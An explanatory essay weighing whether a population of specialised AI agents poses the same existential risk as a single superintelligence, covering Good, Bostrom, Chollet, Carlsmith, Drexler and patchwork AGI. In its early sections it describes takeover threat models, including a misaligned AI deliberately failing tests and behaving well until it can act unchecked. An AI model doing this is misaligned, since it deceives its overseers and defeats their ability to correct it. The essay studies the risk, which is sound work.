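# Whether many AI systems that outdo humans at human tasks pose the same existential risk as a single superintelligence

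## A single superintelligence and a population of expert AI systems

Many people who study artificial intelligence (AI) worry that it could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. In the best-known argument for this worry, researchers build a single system that outthinks every human. The system then makes itself even more capable and takes control of the world to pursue aims that nobody would have chosen for it.

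So far, companies run very large numbers of AI programs side by side rather than a single superintelligence. These programs beat skilled people at some tasks and fail at others. If this pattern continued, millions of expert systems would divide up the work, with no single mind directing them. Whether that would be any safer depends on how much of the older argument for existential risk requires a single mind.

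### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", a term that now covers any accelerating AI progress caused by AI systems improving AI.

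Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century. The forecast was wrong, but his inference depends on how he defined the machine, not on when it is built, because a machine that surpassed people at everything except designing machines would not set off the process.

Later retellings of Good's paper tend to omit two details. Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention humanity need make only if it were docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He also imagined more machines after the first, all designed by ultraintelligent machines on principles he declined to guess at.

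### Bostrom's argument in five steps

Good explained how machines might leave people behind but said little about why that would end badly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom added the reasons in *Superintelligence* (2014). The resulting argument has five steps.

The single-superintelligence scenario begins when a system becomes far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks and acts as one agent, meaning that it chooses actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) describes the human level of intelligence as an evolutionary accident, far below what physics allows. On that view, nothing would make machines stop at the human level once they reached it.

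The next step is self-improvement. An AI as skilled as its makers at designing AI can improve its own intelligence, which makes it better at further improvement, as in Good's intelligence explosion. This step adds a motive to Good's account, since a more capable version of the AI would be better at achieving almost any goal.

Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that a high level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be kind or wise. A machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi is possible, and technically much easier to build than one whose goal is to promote human welfare. A system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject.

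An AI with a misaligned goal can do harm without being hostile. Bostrom's "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means, such as resources and protection from interference. Suppose that a factory AI has the goal of making at least one million paperclips. It would have a reason to continue after the millionth, because a careful reasoner never puts the probability of having miscounted at exactly zero. Making one more paperclip, recounting, or adding another building full of computers would always raise the chance of success slightly. Nothing in the goal counts against these extra steps, even when they use resources that people need to live.

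In the fourth step, the system gains the power to act on such a plan. Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence might well gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is the ability of an actor or group to disempower everyone else if it tries. Much of this argument depends on how fast the system improves itself. If it goes from human level to far beyond it very quickly, there is little time for rivals to catch up or for governments to react.

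Last, nobody could correct the mistake afterwards, so people would have to solve the problem of control before the first such system existed. Bostrom argues that testing the system in a closed environment would not reliably reveal the problem, because a misaligned system would also behave well if it understood that its release depended on it. It might even fail some tests on purpose to seem weaker than it is. It would drop the pretence only once people could no longer stop it, a change that Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn".

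Bostrom argues that all this gives reason to fear that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome, but acknowledges that the argument is incomplete. The book also covers "multipolar" futures, in which no single actor comes out on top. Bostrom's definition of existential risk differs a little from the one given above, because it depends on whether intelligent life that began on Earth keeps its potential for a desirable future. A future in which machines ruled well might not count as a catastrophe under that definition, but it does under the one used here if people have permanently lost their say.

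According to the philosopher David Thorstad, defenders of the idea of an intelligence explosion include the philosophers David Chalmers and Bostrom, as well as Good, Ray Solomonoff and Stuart Russell, who are leading figures in AI.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

The word "superintelligence" suggests one enormous mind, but Bostrom uses it more broadly and distinguishes three forms.

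A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. Bostrom gives the example of a mind that runs a million times faster than a human one. Light takes about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth, which would feel like about 19 hours to such a mind. Telephoning a colleague on the other side of the world would therefore seem to take as long as flying there takes a person today.

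A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general fields, vastly exceeds that of any existing system. Bostrom imagines a planet called MegaEarth, with our technology for communicating and coordinating but a million times our population. If one person in every 10 billion has the gifts of a Newton or an Einstein, then 7 billion people multiplied by a million gives 700,000 such geniuses alive at once. No inhabitant of MegaEarth is cleverer than the cleverest people here. (The figure counts minds, of course, and discoveries need not grow in step with them.)

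A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter qualitatively. Bostrom compares the gap between its thinking and ours to the gap between our thinking and that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. Having more chimpanzees, or chimpanzees that think faster, would not produce a theory of gravity.

These three forms suit different work. A collective does best on problems that split into parts that different workers can solve and check separately, such as building a space shuttle. It does worst when the parts depend closely on one another, and Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce *In Search of Lost Time*. This seems to make a single great mind more dangerous than a collective. But Bostrom adds that any of the three forms could in time develop the technology to create the others, which weakens the contrast because a collective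 could then build a quality superintelligence.

There is also no sharp line between a collective and a single mind. Bostrom thinks the inhabitants of MegaEarth might eventually merge into one intellect if they kept improving how they communicate and work together. A collective can also be very capable without being wise. It might run most businesses and invent most technologies, but still neglect the precautions that would keep it from destroying itself.

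### Millions of copies, each better than people at something

The alternative picture starts with expert AI systems, which each outperform skilled humans at some human tasks but are not assumed to be far better than humans at everything. One might be better at radiology than any human but poor at negotiation. An AI civilization is a large population of such systems that divide labour, share knowledge and build the next generation of AI.

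The population can be large because AI systems can be copied. A copy is one running instance of a trained model, and thousands can run at once from the same weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. A human specialist takes decades to raise and educate, but once an AI specialist is trained, it can work in as many places as there are computers to run it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues point out in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that copying can also carry over an AI system's memory, so that a new copy starts with all the experience of the old one.

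The same report illustrates how large such a population could grow. Each year, hardware has improved by a factor of about 1.5, spending on it has grown by a factor of about 2.5, and better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. Together these multiply effective computing power by about 11.25 a year, which the report rounds down to 10. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion, enough in principle to replace each copy running today with more copies than there are people on Earth. The calculation is hypothetical, since the trends may slow and larger models would use up part of the gain, but even a thousandth of the increase would allow a very large population.

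Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, consider the forecast of a "single, titanic mind" almost certainly wrong. They expect eight billion people to deal with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions, in a society that grows more capable the way a city does. If they are right, policies designed to guard against a single mind would target "a technology that may never exist". Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, also think general capability may first appear in a network of agents, but they are more worried, because most existing safety methods assume one powerful system that its developers can test before release.

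The distinction between a single superintelligence and a population of AI systems is less clear than it seems. Genewein and colleagues allow that one superintelligence might consist of millions of instances working in parallel, much as today's language models do. They imagine societies of such systems as vast collectives of nearly identical members in constant communication, or as shifting markets of very different specialists. The first kind would come close to Bostrom's unified intellect, even though it would contain millions of systems.

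Each system in a population of expert AIs is assumed to be less capable than a superintelligence, and the systems may or may not share a goal. Few people would feel safer with a million copies of a superintelligence that all had the same goal, so any argument that a population is safer has to rest on the limits of its members or the differences between them.

### Three objections to the classic argument

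Critics of the classic argument have attacked it at several points, and three of their objections bear on the choice between the two pictures.

One view is that the danger requires general intelligence, which does not exist. The AI researcher François Chollet argued this in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, on the ground that all intelligence is specialised. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said much the same in December 2025, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly said LeCun was wrong (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*).

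Another argument is that specialised systems need not have goals of their own. Eric Drexler made this case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which describes a future of AI services that each perform a bounded task. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* illustrates the idea with a superhuman translation program that would have no wish to take over the world.

The third objection is that no single mind could build better AI alone. In a summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet holds that human intelligence resides mostly in civilization and only partly in the brain. On this view, a civilization builds the successor to its machines.

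Chollet was arguing against a common opinion. His essay cites a 2015 survey in which 29% of the AI researchers who answered thought an intelligence explosion likely or highly likely, and another 21% called it a serious possibility. Eliezer Yudkowsky rebutted the essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017).

The objections bear on the steps about capability, goals and self-improvement. They leave the last two, about power and correction, largely alone.

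### AI in December 2026

The strongest AI systems of December 2026 are general-purpose models that companies and researchers run as agents, singly or in large teams, so they fit neither picture exactly. Genewein and colleagues list some of the results: a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. They also note that the specialists in today's agent teams are often the same general model with different instructions, and that the teams gain mostly from working in parallel. Today's population of AI systems therefore consists largely of generalists, many of them copies of one another.

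Each step of the classic argument raises its own question once such a population takes the place of the single mind.

| Step in the argument about one superintelligence | Matching question about a population of AI systems |
|---|---|
| A system becomes far more capable than people. | Can many systems, each expert at some tasks, do together what one far more capable mind could do? |
| It improves itself. | Can a population of AI systems speed up the building of better AI as much as one self-improving mind could? |
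| Its goals are not ours. | Can a group of systems pursue a goal that nobody intended, and would the systems they build inherit it? |
| It gains decisive power. | Could many systems near human level disempower humanity, or would they hold one another back? |
| Nobody can correct it. | Could people lose the ability to correct or switch off the population, even if no single system resisted them? |

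## Whether the danger depends on general intelligence

If all intelligence is specialised, as Chollet and LeCun argue, the classic argument might fail at its first step, but it might still hold if a few particular abilities are enough to make AI dangerous.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In his 2017 essay on the intelligence explosion, Chollet supported the claim with a mathematical result, the "no free lunch" theorem. David Wolpert and William Macready published a well-known version in 1997. It concerns algorithms that look for the best value of an unknown function f by trying one new point after another. Write d for the series of values that an algorithm has found after m tries. Then for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

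Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where each sum covers every possible function f. In other words, no algorithm has an advantage over any other if all possible problems count equally. A sophisticated search does no better on average than picking points at random.

Coin flips show why. Three flips can come out in eight ways. Someone who always guesses that the third flip will match the second is right for four of them (HHH, THH, HTT and TTT), and someone who always guesses the opposite is right for the other four. If every sequence is equally likely, experience doesn't help either, because a thousand heads in a row are as likely to be followed by tails as by another head.

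Chollet concluded that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. He argued that humans are specialised in the problem of being human, just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses. In his essay, he imagined a newborn human brain in an octopus's body and questioned whether it would survive more than a few days.

### Yudkowsky's four predictors

Yudkowsky accepted the theorem but denied that it is relevant to AI. His reply, which MIRI published, compares four ways of predicting a sequence of coin flips, from the narrowest to the most general.

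The narrowest predictor always gives heads a probability of 0.73. No other predictor can beat it if the coin lands heads 73% of the time, but it never adjusts to any other coin.

Laplace's rule of succession starts with no opinion about the coin and learns from the flips. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip a probability of heads of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

The rule's estimate is 1/2 before any flips. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it is (150 + 1) / (150 + 75 + 2) = 151/227, or about 0.67. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the estimate gets close to 0.73 within a couple of hundred flips, so the fixed guess is more accurate only briefly. The rule also adjusts if the coin lands heads 7% of the time, while the fixed guess stays badly wrong.

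A human is more general still, because people notice the order of the flips as well as their frequency. If the 225 flips came as heads, heads, tails, repeated 75 times, Laplace's rule would still give heads a probability of 0.67, but a person would be almost certain that the next flip would be heads.

Solomonoff induction is the most general of the four, but it is a mathematical ideal that no real computer could run. It covers every sequence a computer program could produce and gives more weight to those with shorter programs, so it can learn any pattern a short program generates, including patterns no person would spot.

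Laplace's rule, a person and Solomonoff induction need not do much worse than a 50–50 guess on a sequence with no pattern. Their generality makes their predictions only slightly worse there, and it helps them a great deal wherever there is something to learn.

The no free lunch theorem gives equal weight to every possible sequence, and almost all of these are noise. Fewer than one in 500 binary sequences of a given length can come from a program at least ten bits shorter than the sequence, because there are too few short programs. Almost all the problems in the theorem's average are therefore ones that nobody could solve. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems, by contrast, disproportionately produce data with simple patterns.

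Yudkowsky's own example is walking on the Moon. Human evolution did not prepare people for it, but they managed because the laws of physics are the same there as on Earth. He also expects that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, much as they have learned to drive cars and fly aircraft.

A weaker form of Chollet's point holds, since any intelligence has to suit the kinds of patterns in its world. But this offers little reassurance about the danger, because an AI would need to work well only in the world it shares with people.

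### LeCun, Hassabis and superhuman adaptable intelligence

LeCun and Hassabis took up the same dispute in December 2025. The Decoder reported that LeCun called the apparent generality of human intelligence an illusion. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they lack the memory to search through enough possible sequences of moves.

Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. But a general system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and Hassabis thinks human brains and today's large AI models come close to this. He also drew a different lesson from chess, pointing out that people may play it imperfectly, but they invented it, along with science and the Boeing 747,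 using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

LeCun and three co-authors replied in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). The paper argues that people have too little memory, time and attention to handle more than a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that they feel general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. It also argues that a system with a fixed amount of energy has less for each task as it takes on more of them. Training one network on several tasks can even make it worse at them, if the tasks compete for the network's capacity. LeCun and his co-authors therefore expect a protein-folding specialist to beat a machine that folds both proteins and laundry.

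AI that matches people in every area is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to pursue "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead. Such a system can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks they cannot do. They would measure progress by how quickly the system acquires new skills.

A system that met this definition would not be any safer. Humans can break into computers, plan wars, persuade voters and design AI, and the system could learn to outdo them at all of these tasks. Once it had learned to design AI, it would have the ability that Good's intelligence explosion depends on. The definition is in one respect more demanding than that of AGI, because it also covers useful tasks that humans cannot do.

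Specialisation could still help in practice. If engineers had to train each skill separately, a company could build the protein specialist without teaching it persuasion. But this protection depends on people deciding what the system learns, so it weakens if the system can start learning new skills by itself. It also weakens as learning speeds up, because people have less time to notice a dangerous skill developing, and the paper proposes aiming for faster learning.

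Goldfeder and colleagues present their proposal as a research goal, not as a safety measure. LeCun doubts the danger for a separate reason, that being intelligent does not make something want to dominate. His objection is to the classic argument's step about goals, and it would be equally strong or weak if intelligence were perfectly general.

### Whether AI abilities rise together

Researchers can measure how general today's AI systems are, and psychologists have long studied the same question in people. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single underlying factor, *g*. One way to look for such a factor is to find the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. In people, this sum typically captures 40–60% of the variation.

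Researchers have applied similar methods to AI models, using benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) in place of mental tests. The general factor is usually stronger than in people. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac in which the factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75%, based on 156 models and ten benchmarks.

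Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that a general factor accounts for 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, after rescaling the scores so that each benchmark has equal variance. If the scores were unrelated and there were many models, the share would be about 20%.

Some analyses find more than one factor. A 2023 study of 29 language models by Burnell and colleagues found three, labelled reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements mainly to changes in which models researchers test and to sets of benchmarks too narrow to represent the full range of mental tasks.

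*Benchmark correlations*, by the research group Epoch AI, covers a broader collection of benchmarks. It reports a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings that two benchmarks give, where 1 would mean that both rank the models identically. The figure is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Because the rankings agree this much, Epoch AI feels able to combine 41 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

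Correlations like these could arise simply because newer models are better at everything. Krakauer checked this by subtracting the average improvement over time from each model's scores. The general factor still accounted for 77% of the variation, so a model that is unusually good for its date at one thing tends to be unusually good at others.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 80% among those from the next six months. It then fell to 64% with the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests AI is becoming a society of minds. But the 64% comes from four models, which is far too few to establish a trend.

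Why abilities rise together matters more for safety than the exact percentage. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of that work because customers want models with many abilities. Training a model for office work might also make it good at hacking in a deep world, while in a contingent world the developer could leave hacking out.

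Epoch AI found evidence for the contingent world, though it acknowledges that the evidence is slight. The general factor captures about half the variation in its data, and a much smaller factor distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made the models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI also expects developers to keep paying for improvement in every direction as long as they have the money. If so, either world would probably produce models with broad abilities.

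### How uneven the abilities remain

These correlations compare models with one another, not with people. Models could improve at two tasks in step while all of them remained far better than people at one and far worse at the other.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), which the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab published at the end of August, compares AI models with nine levels of human skill, from the average person to committees of experts. It separates four abilities because a single scale would not work. Most people solve abstract puzzles almost perfectly and do little better than guessing on advanced science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

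The best models had scored above every human baseline on tests of scientific knowledge and reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, the best model scored 94.6% and human experts scored 81.2%. On a chemistry test of weapons-relevant knowledge, the scores were 80.9% and 43.3%. The lab warns that these tests measure wide recall more than the ability to do research.

The best models were about level with a skilled generalist at working through long tasks as agents. If the trend continued, they would overtake committees of experts by mid-2027. They were weakest at abstract puzzles, where they had probably passed the average person but not experts. The lab projected that they would match experts at these puzzles in spring 2027 and pass the top human performers by mid-2028. The fourth ability, answering older kinds of test question, gives no useful comparison because nobody had run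 those tests on recent models.

These results are uncertain because the lab had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark. In four of its ten runs, the human levels also came out differently. In those runs, the best models were still below the average person at puzzles but were closer to passing every human level as agents.

AI abilities in 2026 were thus broad but uneven. Models were weakest at abstract puzzles, but weakness in the skills needed to take over a country would have been more reassuring.

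### Two meanings of intelligence

Some philosophers think the classic argument goes wrong in its use of the word "intelligence". Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

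Müller and Cannon think each premise is true under a different meaning of "intelligence". To escape human control, an AI would need general intelligence like ours, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. If the meaning changes between premises, the conclusion does not follow.

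Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A chess program is closer to the soldier. It plays superbly but has no information about anything beyond the board, so it is not a threat to anyone. To become dangerous, it would have to work out that it could win more often by securing its electricity supply or killing its opponents. They argue that a machine able to take such a wide view should also be able to ask whether winning at chess is worth it.

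Müller and Cannon also imagine "AlphaGo+++", a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. According to the classic argument, this machine could work out that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it would never conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go, a limit that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary.

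The mathematician Olle Häggström disagrees, arguing in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent machine could reflect on its goal, but it would judge any change by the goal it already had. For example, if a machine whose goal is to make paperclips considered protecting ecosystems instead, it would compare how many paperclips each goal would lead to, and would usually keep its original one.

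Häggström's machine can change its goal in some circumstances. Suppose a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the machine unless it switches to protecting ecosystems, and offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips in return. The machine would switch, because that leads to more paperclips.

Häggström replies that AlphaGo+++ could consider a statement without concluding that it is true. It could consider the statement that killing all humans has negative utility. But if "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the statement is false, and a more intelligent machine would be less likely to accept it. Häggström concedes that objective moral truths would complicate matters, but he does not think they would protect people from the risk.

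Häggström's argument is the stronger one. Müller and Cannon point out that people sometimes revise their goals for ethical reasons. But people also reflect at length and go on doing harm, so the ability to reflect doesn't guarantee safety. Häggström's reply, though, assumes a machine with one fixed goal by which it judges everything else, and the AI systems that companies train may not have such a goal.

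Müller and Cannon's argument is least reassuring about specialised systems. If an AI needs general intelligence to recognise that its goal is bad, a narrow system will never recognise it. They accept that such a system could do very significant damage, perhaps even cause a catastrophe, if people designed or used it badly, but they expect the damage to stay limited because a narrow system could not look beyond its task. That expectation would fail for a system that had a wide view of the world but never questioned its goal.

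### Which abilities the danger needs

One way round the dispute is to list the properties that would make a system dangerous, rather than ask whether it is intelligent. The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks the focus on intelligence is a distraction. Intelligence alone has rarely given anyone great influence, as the life of the prodigy William James Sidis illustrates. Barak worries instead about people deploying technology whose behaviour they cannot predict and whose consequences could be very bad. That concern applies to AI at any level of generality, but it does not identify the systems most likely to take power.

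The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) focuses on AI systems with three properties. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, political or military strategy, and persuasion. It has the ability to plan if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans towards an objective. It has strategic awareness if that model is accurate enough to predict the effects of gaining and keeping power over people.

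A system can meet all these conditions while being poor at most things, because advanced capability requires only some powerful skills. Carlsmith's argument never requires a machine that beats people at everything. Meeting the conditions does not make a system misaligned, and the argument needs further premises about why people would build such systems and how hard it would be to give them safe goals.

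Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, gives generality a larger role. In the *Executive summary* of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines autonomy (acting independently), generality (broad scope and the ability to adapt to new tasks) and intelligence (being good at mental work). He thinks systems that lack at least one of these could serve as tools, with risks that people can govern. He would hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that have all three.

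In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the same work, Aguirre describes a fully general system as AI that can do essentially every human mental task at least as well as top experts. No single human can do that, and he compares it to the combined intelligence of a large group of top experts. Since he measures even a single dangerous system against a group, a population of AI specialists might together meet the same standard.

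Carlsmith and Aguirre disagree about a system with a few superhuman skills and many gaps. A brilliant hacker and persuader that cannot solve simple visual puzzles can meet Carlsmith's conditions, provided that it plans and understands power. On Aguirre's account, the gaps make it less general and so less worrying. Carlsmith's account seems closer to how people gain power, since no conqueror has needed to be good at everything. Still, some breadth is hard to avoid, because a system has to know a fair amount about people, money, machines and institutions to understand what power would achieve.

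Three familiar kinds of AI show how far apart these properties can be.

| Property | Chess engine | Protein-structure model | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman at tasks that bring power (Carlsmith) | No, only at chess | In part, at one step of biological research | At some tasks, such as finding flaws in software |
| Plans (Carlsmith) | Only moves on the board | No | Yes |
| Strategic awareness (Carlsmith) | None | None | Considerable, from the text it learned from |
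| Autonomy (Aguirre) | Plays a whole game alone | None | As much as its users allow |
| Generality (Aguirre) | One game | One family of tasks | Very broad |

A chess engine plays better than any human and plans many moves ahead, but it models only the game. A faster computer would improve its play but give it no information about electricity or people.

A protein-structure model such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Its predictions can help people design medicines. Someone might also misuse them to design a weapon, but the model has no plans of its own.

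A general-purpose agent comes much closer to matching both lists. It can plan, and it has learned from a vast amount of writing about politics, business and computer security. In 2026 its abilities were still uneven, but it could make up for some of its gaps by using other programs. For example, an agent that needed the shape of a protein could run AlphaFold to predict it. So in a population of AI systems, only a few might need strategic awareness, and narrow specialists could supply the skills those few lacked.

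## How specialised systems combine into general capability

An agent can run AlphaFold to predict a protein's shape, which it couldn't do by itself. If AI systems could use one another's skills like this in every field, a population of specialists might be able to do whatever a general mind could.

### Drexler's AI services

Drexler described this possibility in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), before companies sold AI agents, and called it Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Each service is a bounded task, such as translating a text or recognising a face. Research and development produces the systems that perform these tasks.

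Research and development also consists of tasks, many of them narrow and technical, so developers can automate it piece by piece. Each piece helps them create further services faster. Eventually the services would include developing new services, and the collection would then be general. If a customer needed something that no existing service covered, the development services could produce one that did. In a talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler said that the C in CAIS "does the work of the G in AGI".

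Drexler also separates learning from competence. People call children intelligent for learning quickly and experts intelligent for performing well. An expert who lost the ability to learn would still perform well. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine by its performance. Developers usually train an AI system before putting it to work, so a learning method could be completely general even if every system it produced was a specialist.

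In the talk, Drexler doubted that it made sense to train one system on everything. He regarded organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis as separate tasks because they have no common measure of success. Developers have since trained single models on text from nearly every field, and the same model can discuss both chemistry and Greek. CAIS can accommodate much of this, because it allows for broad services as well as narrow ones, and one general model can supply many of them.

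Whether such a collection would have goals of its own is a separate question. Drexler expected risks even if it had none, because people could use the services to do harm directly or to build dangerous agents.

### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed Drexler's idea into the hypothesis of a "patchwork AGI", a general capability that a network of cooperating systems has but no single system in it does. Their argument starts from the uneven abilities of AI models.

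Developers add to this unevenness with scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and guides it through a task. Scaffolding designed for one field can make an agent better in that field and worse elsewhere. Cost also contributes, because the most capable models are too expensive for most tasks. Businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough, which creates a market for specialists.

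Agents with different skills can delegate to one another. Each task goes to the agent that is best at it or has the right tools, a process called routing. If no agent is good enough, the agents can divide the task into smaller ones, restate it or work on it together.

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report that none of four AI agents could produce alone. Agent A, the orchestrator, splits the task and assigns the parts. Agent B searches for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary.

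Agents from different developers can work together like this only if they have a common way to communicate. Two standards that help are Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which connects agents to each other. If 100 agents each needed access to 1,000 tools, engineers would have to write 100,000 connectors to link every pair separately. With a common standard, they would adapt each agent and each tool once, for a total of 1,100 adaptations. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves.

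They also expect economics to influence the timing. Companies that adopted electricity or computers spent money on reorganising before they became more productive. If agents remain expensive and awkward to use, the network will stay sparse. If using them becomes almost effortless, the network could grow faster than the safety measures around it.

General capability might arrive gradually, as agents with new skills join the network, or suddenly, if someone introduces a much better orchestrator that makes fuller use of existing agents. Orchestration has improved faster than some experts expected. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, had predicted that people would need to design teams of agents as carefully as they build companies. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026), he concedes that this was wrong, because the models have learned to organise the work themselves.

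The patchwork might also include people. Agents could hire a human expert to answer a narrow question or do physical work. Tomašev and colleagues would still count this as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, as long as the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work. So a network could become general even if AI couldn't do certain jobs itself.

Companies and research institutes already combine specialists, and Tomašev and colleagues think AI agents could do this better. Agents can exchange information much faster than people can. Many of them may be copies of one model, which makes misunderstandings less likely. A single coordinator could also deal with every agent directly, whereas a large company needs layers of managers.

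*Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) compares the growth of such networks with earlier transitions in the history of life, such as the change from single-celled to multicellular organisms.

### How to recognise a patchwork AGI

A network of agents has no release date, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that people might not notice when it becomes generally intelligent. They propose that a patchwork AGI has emerged when a network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across a range of mental abilities broad enough to count as general intelligence.

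Observers would apply the criterion by tracking the hardest tasks that the best teams of agents can complete, and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They would also map which agents communicate with each other, because a stable cluster that exchanges a lot of information might be acting as a lasting "intelligence core". The change may have no clear threshold, so Tomašev and colleagues recommend watching how fast collective ability grows as well as its level.

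Deciding what a member can do alone is difficult because the answer depends on its tools and its time limit. Agent C can't write a financial report if it can only read documents. But the same underlying model might be able to write one without other agents if its developers gave it a search engine and a way to run code. Time matters because one agent might take ten years to solve a problem that a thousand agents solve in a week. The criterion therefore needs to specify the single agent's tools and time limit. Researchers have run comparisons of that kind on a small scale.

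### An illustration of when numbers help

Some simple arithmetic shows what to expect from such comparisons. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that each agent, working independently, solves a problem with probability *q*, and that anyone can check whether an answer is right. The group fails only if every agent fails, so the probability that *n* agents succeed is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

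| Chance that one agent succeeds | 100 agents | 10,000 agents | 1 million agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 99.995% | Almost exactly 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem, at least one of 10,000 agents working independently will almost certainly solve it, but adding agents doesn't help if each has no chance.

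The formula holds only if both of its assumptions do. If 10,000 agents each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, they would produce about ten correct answers and 9,990 wrong ones, and without a way to check answers, nobody could tell which were which. Voting would not help if many agents made the same mistake.

Independence is also doubtful, because copies of one model tend to share its blind spots. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a tenth of some field, and no chance on the rest. Its average success rate of 1 in 1,000 would overstate what a large group could do, because even 10,000 copies would solve only that tenth of the problems.

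Agents that build on each other's partial results can achieve much more than the same agents working separately. Suppose a problem has three steps, and an agent gets each one right 1% of the time. An agent working alone gets all three right once in a million attempts, so 10,000 separate attempts have about a 1% chance of success. If the agents can check each step before moving on, about 3,300 of them can work on the first step until one gets it right, then pass the result to the next group. Each step is then almost certain to succeed, and so is the whole problem.

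### Experiments with teams of agents

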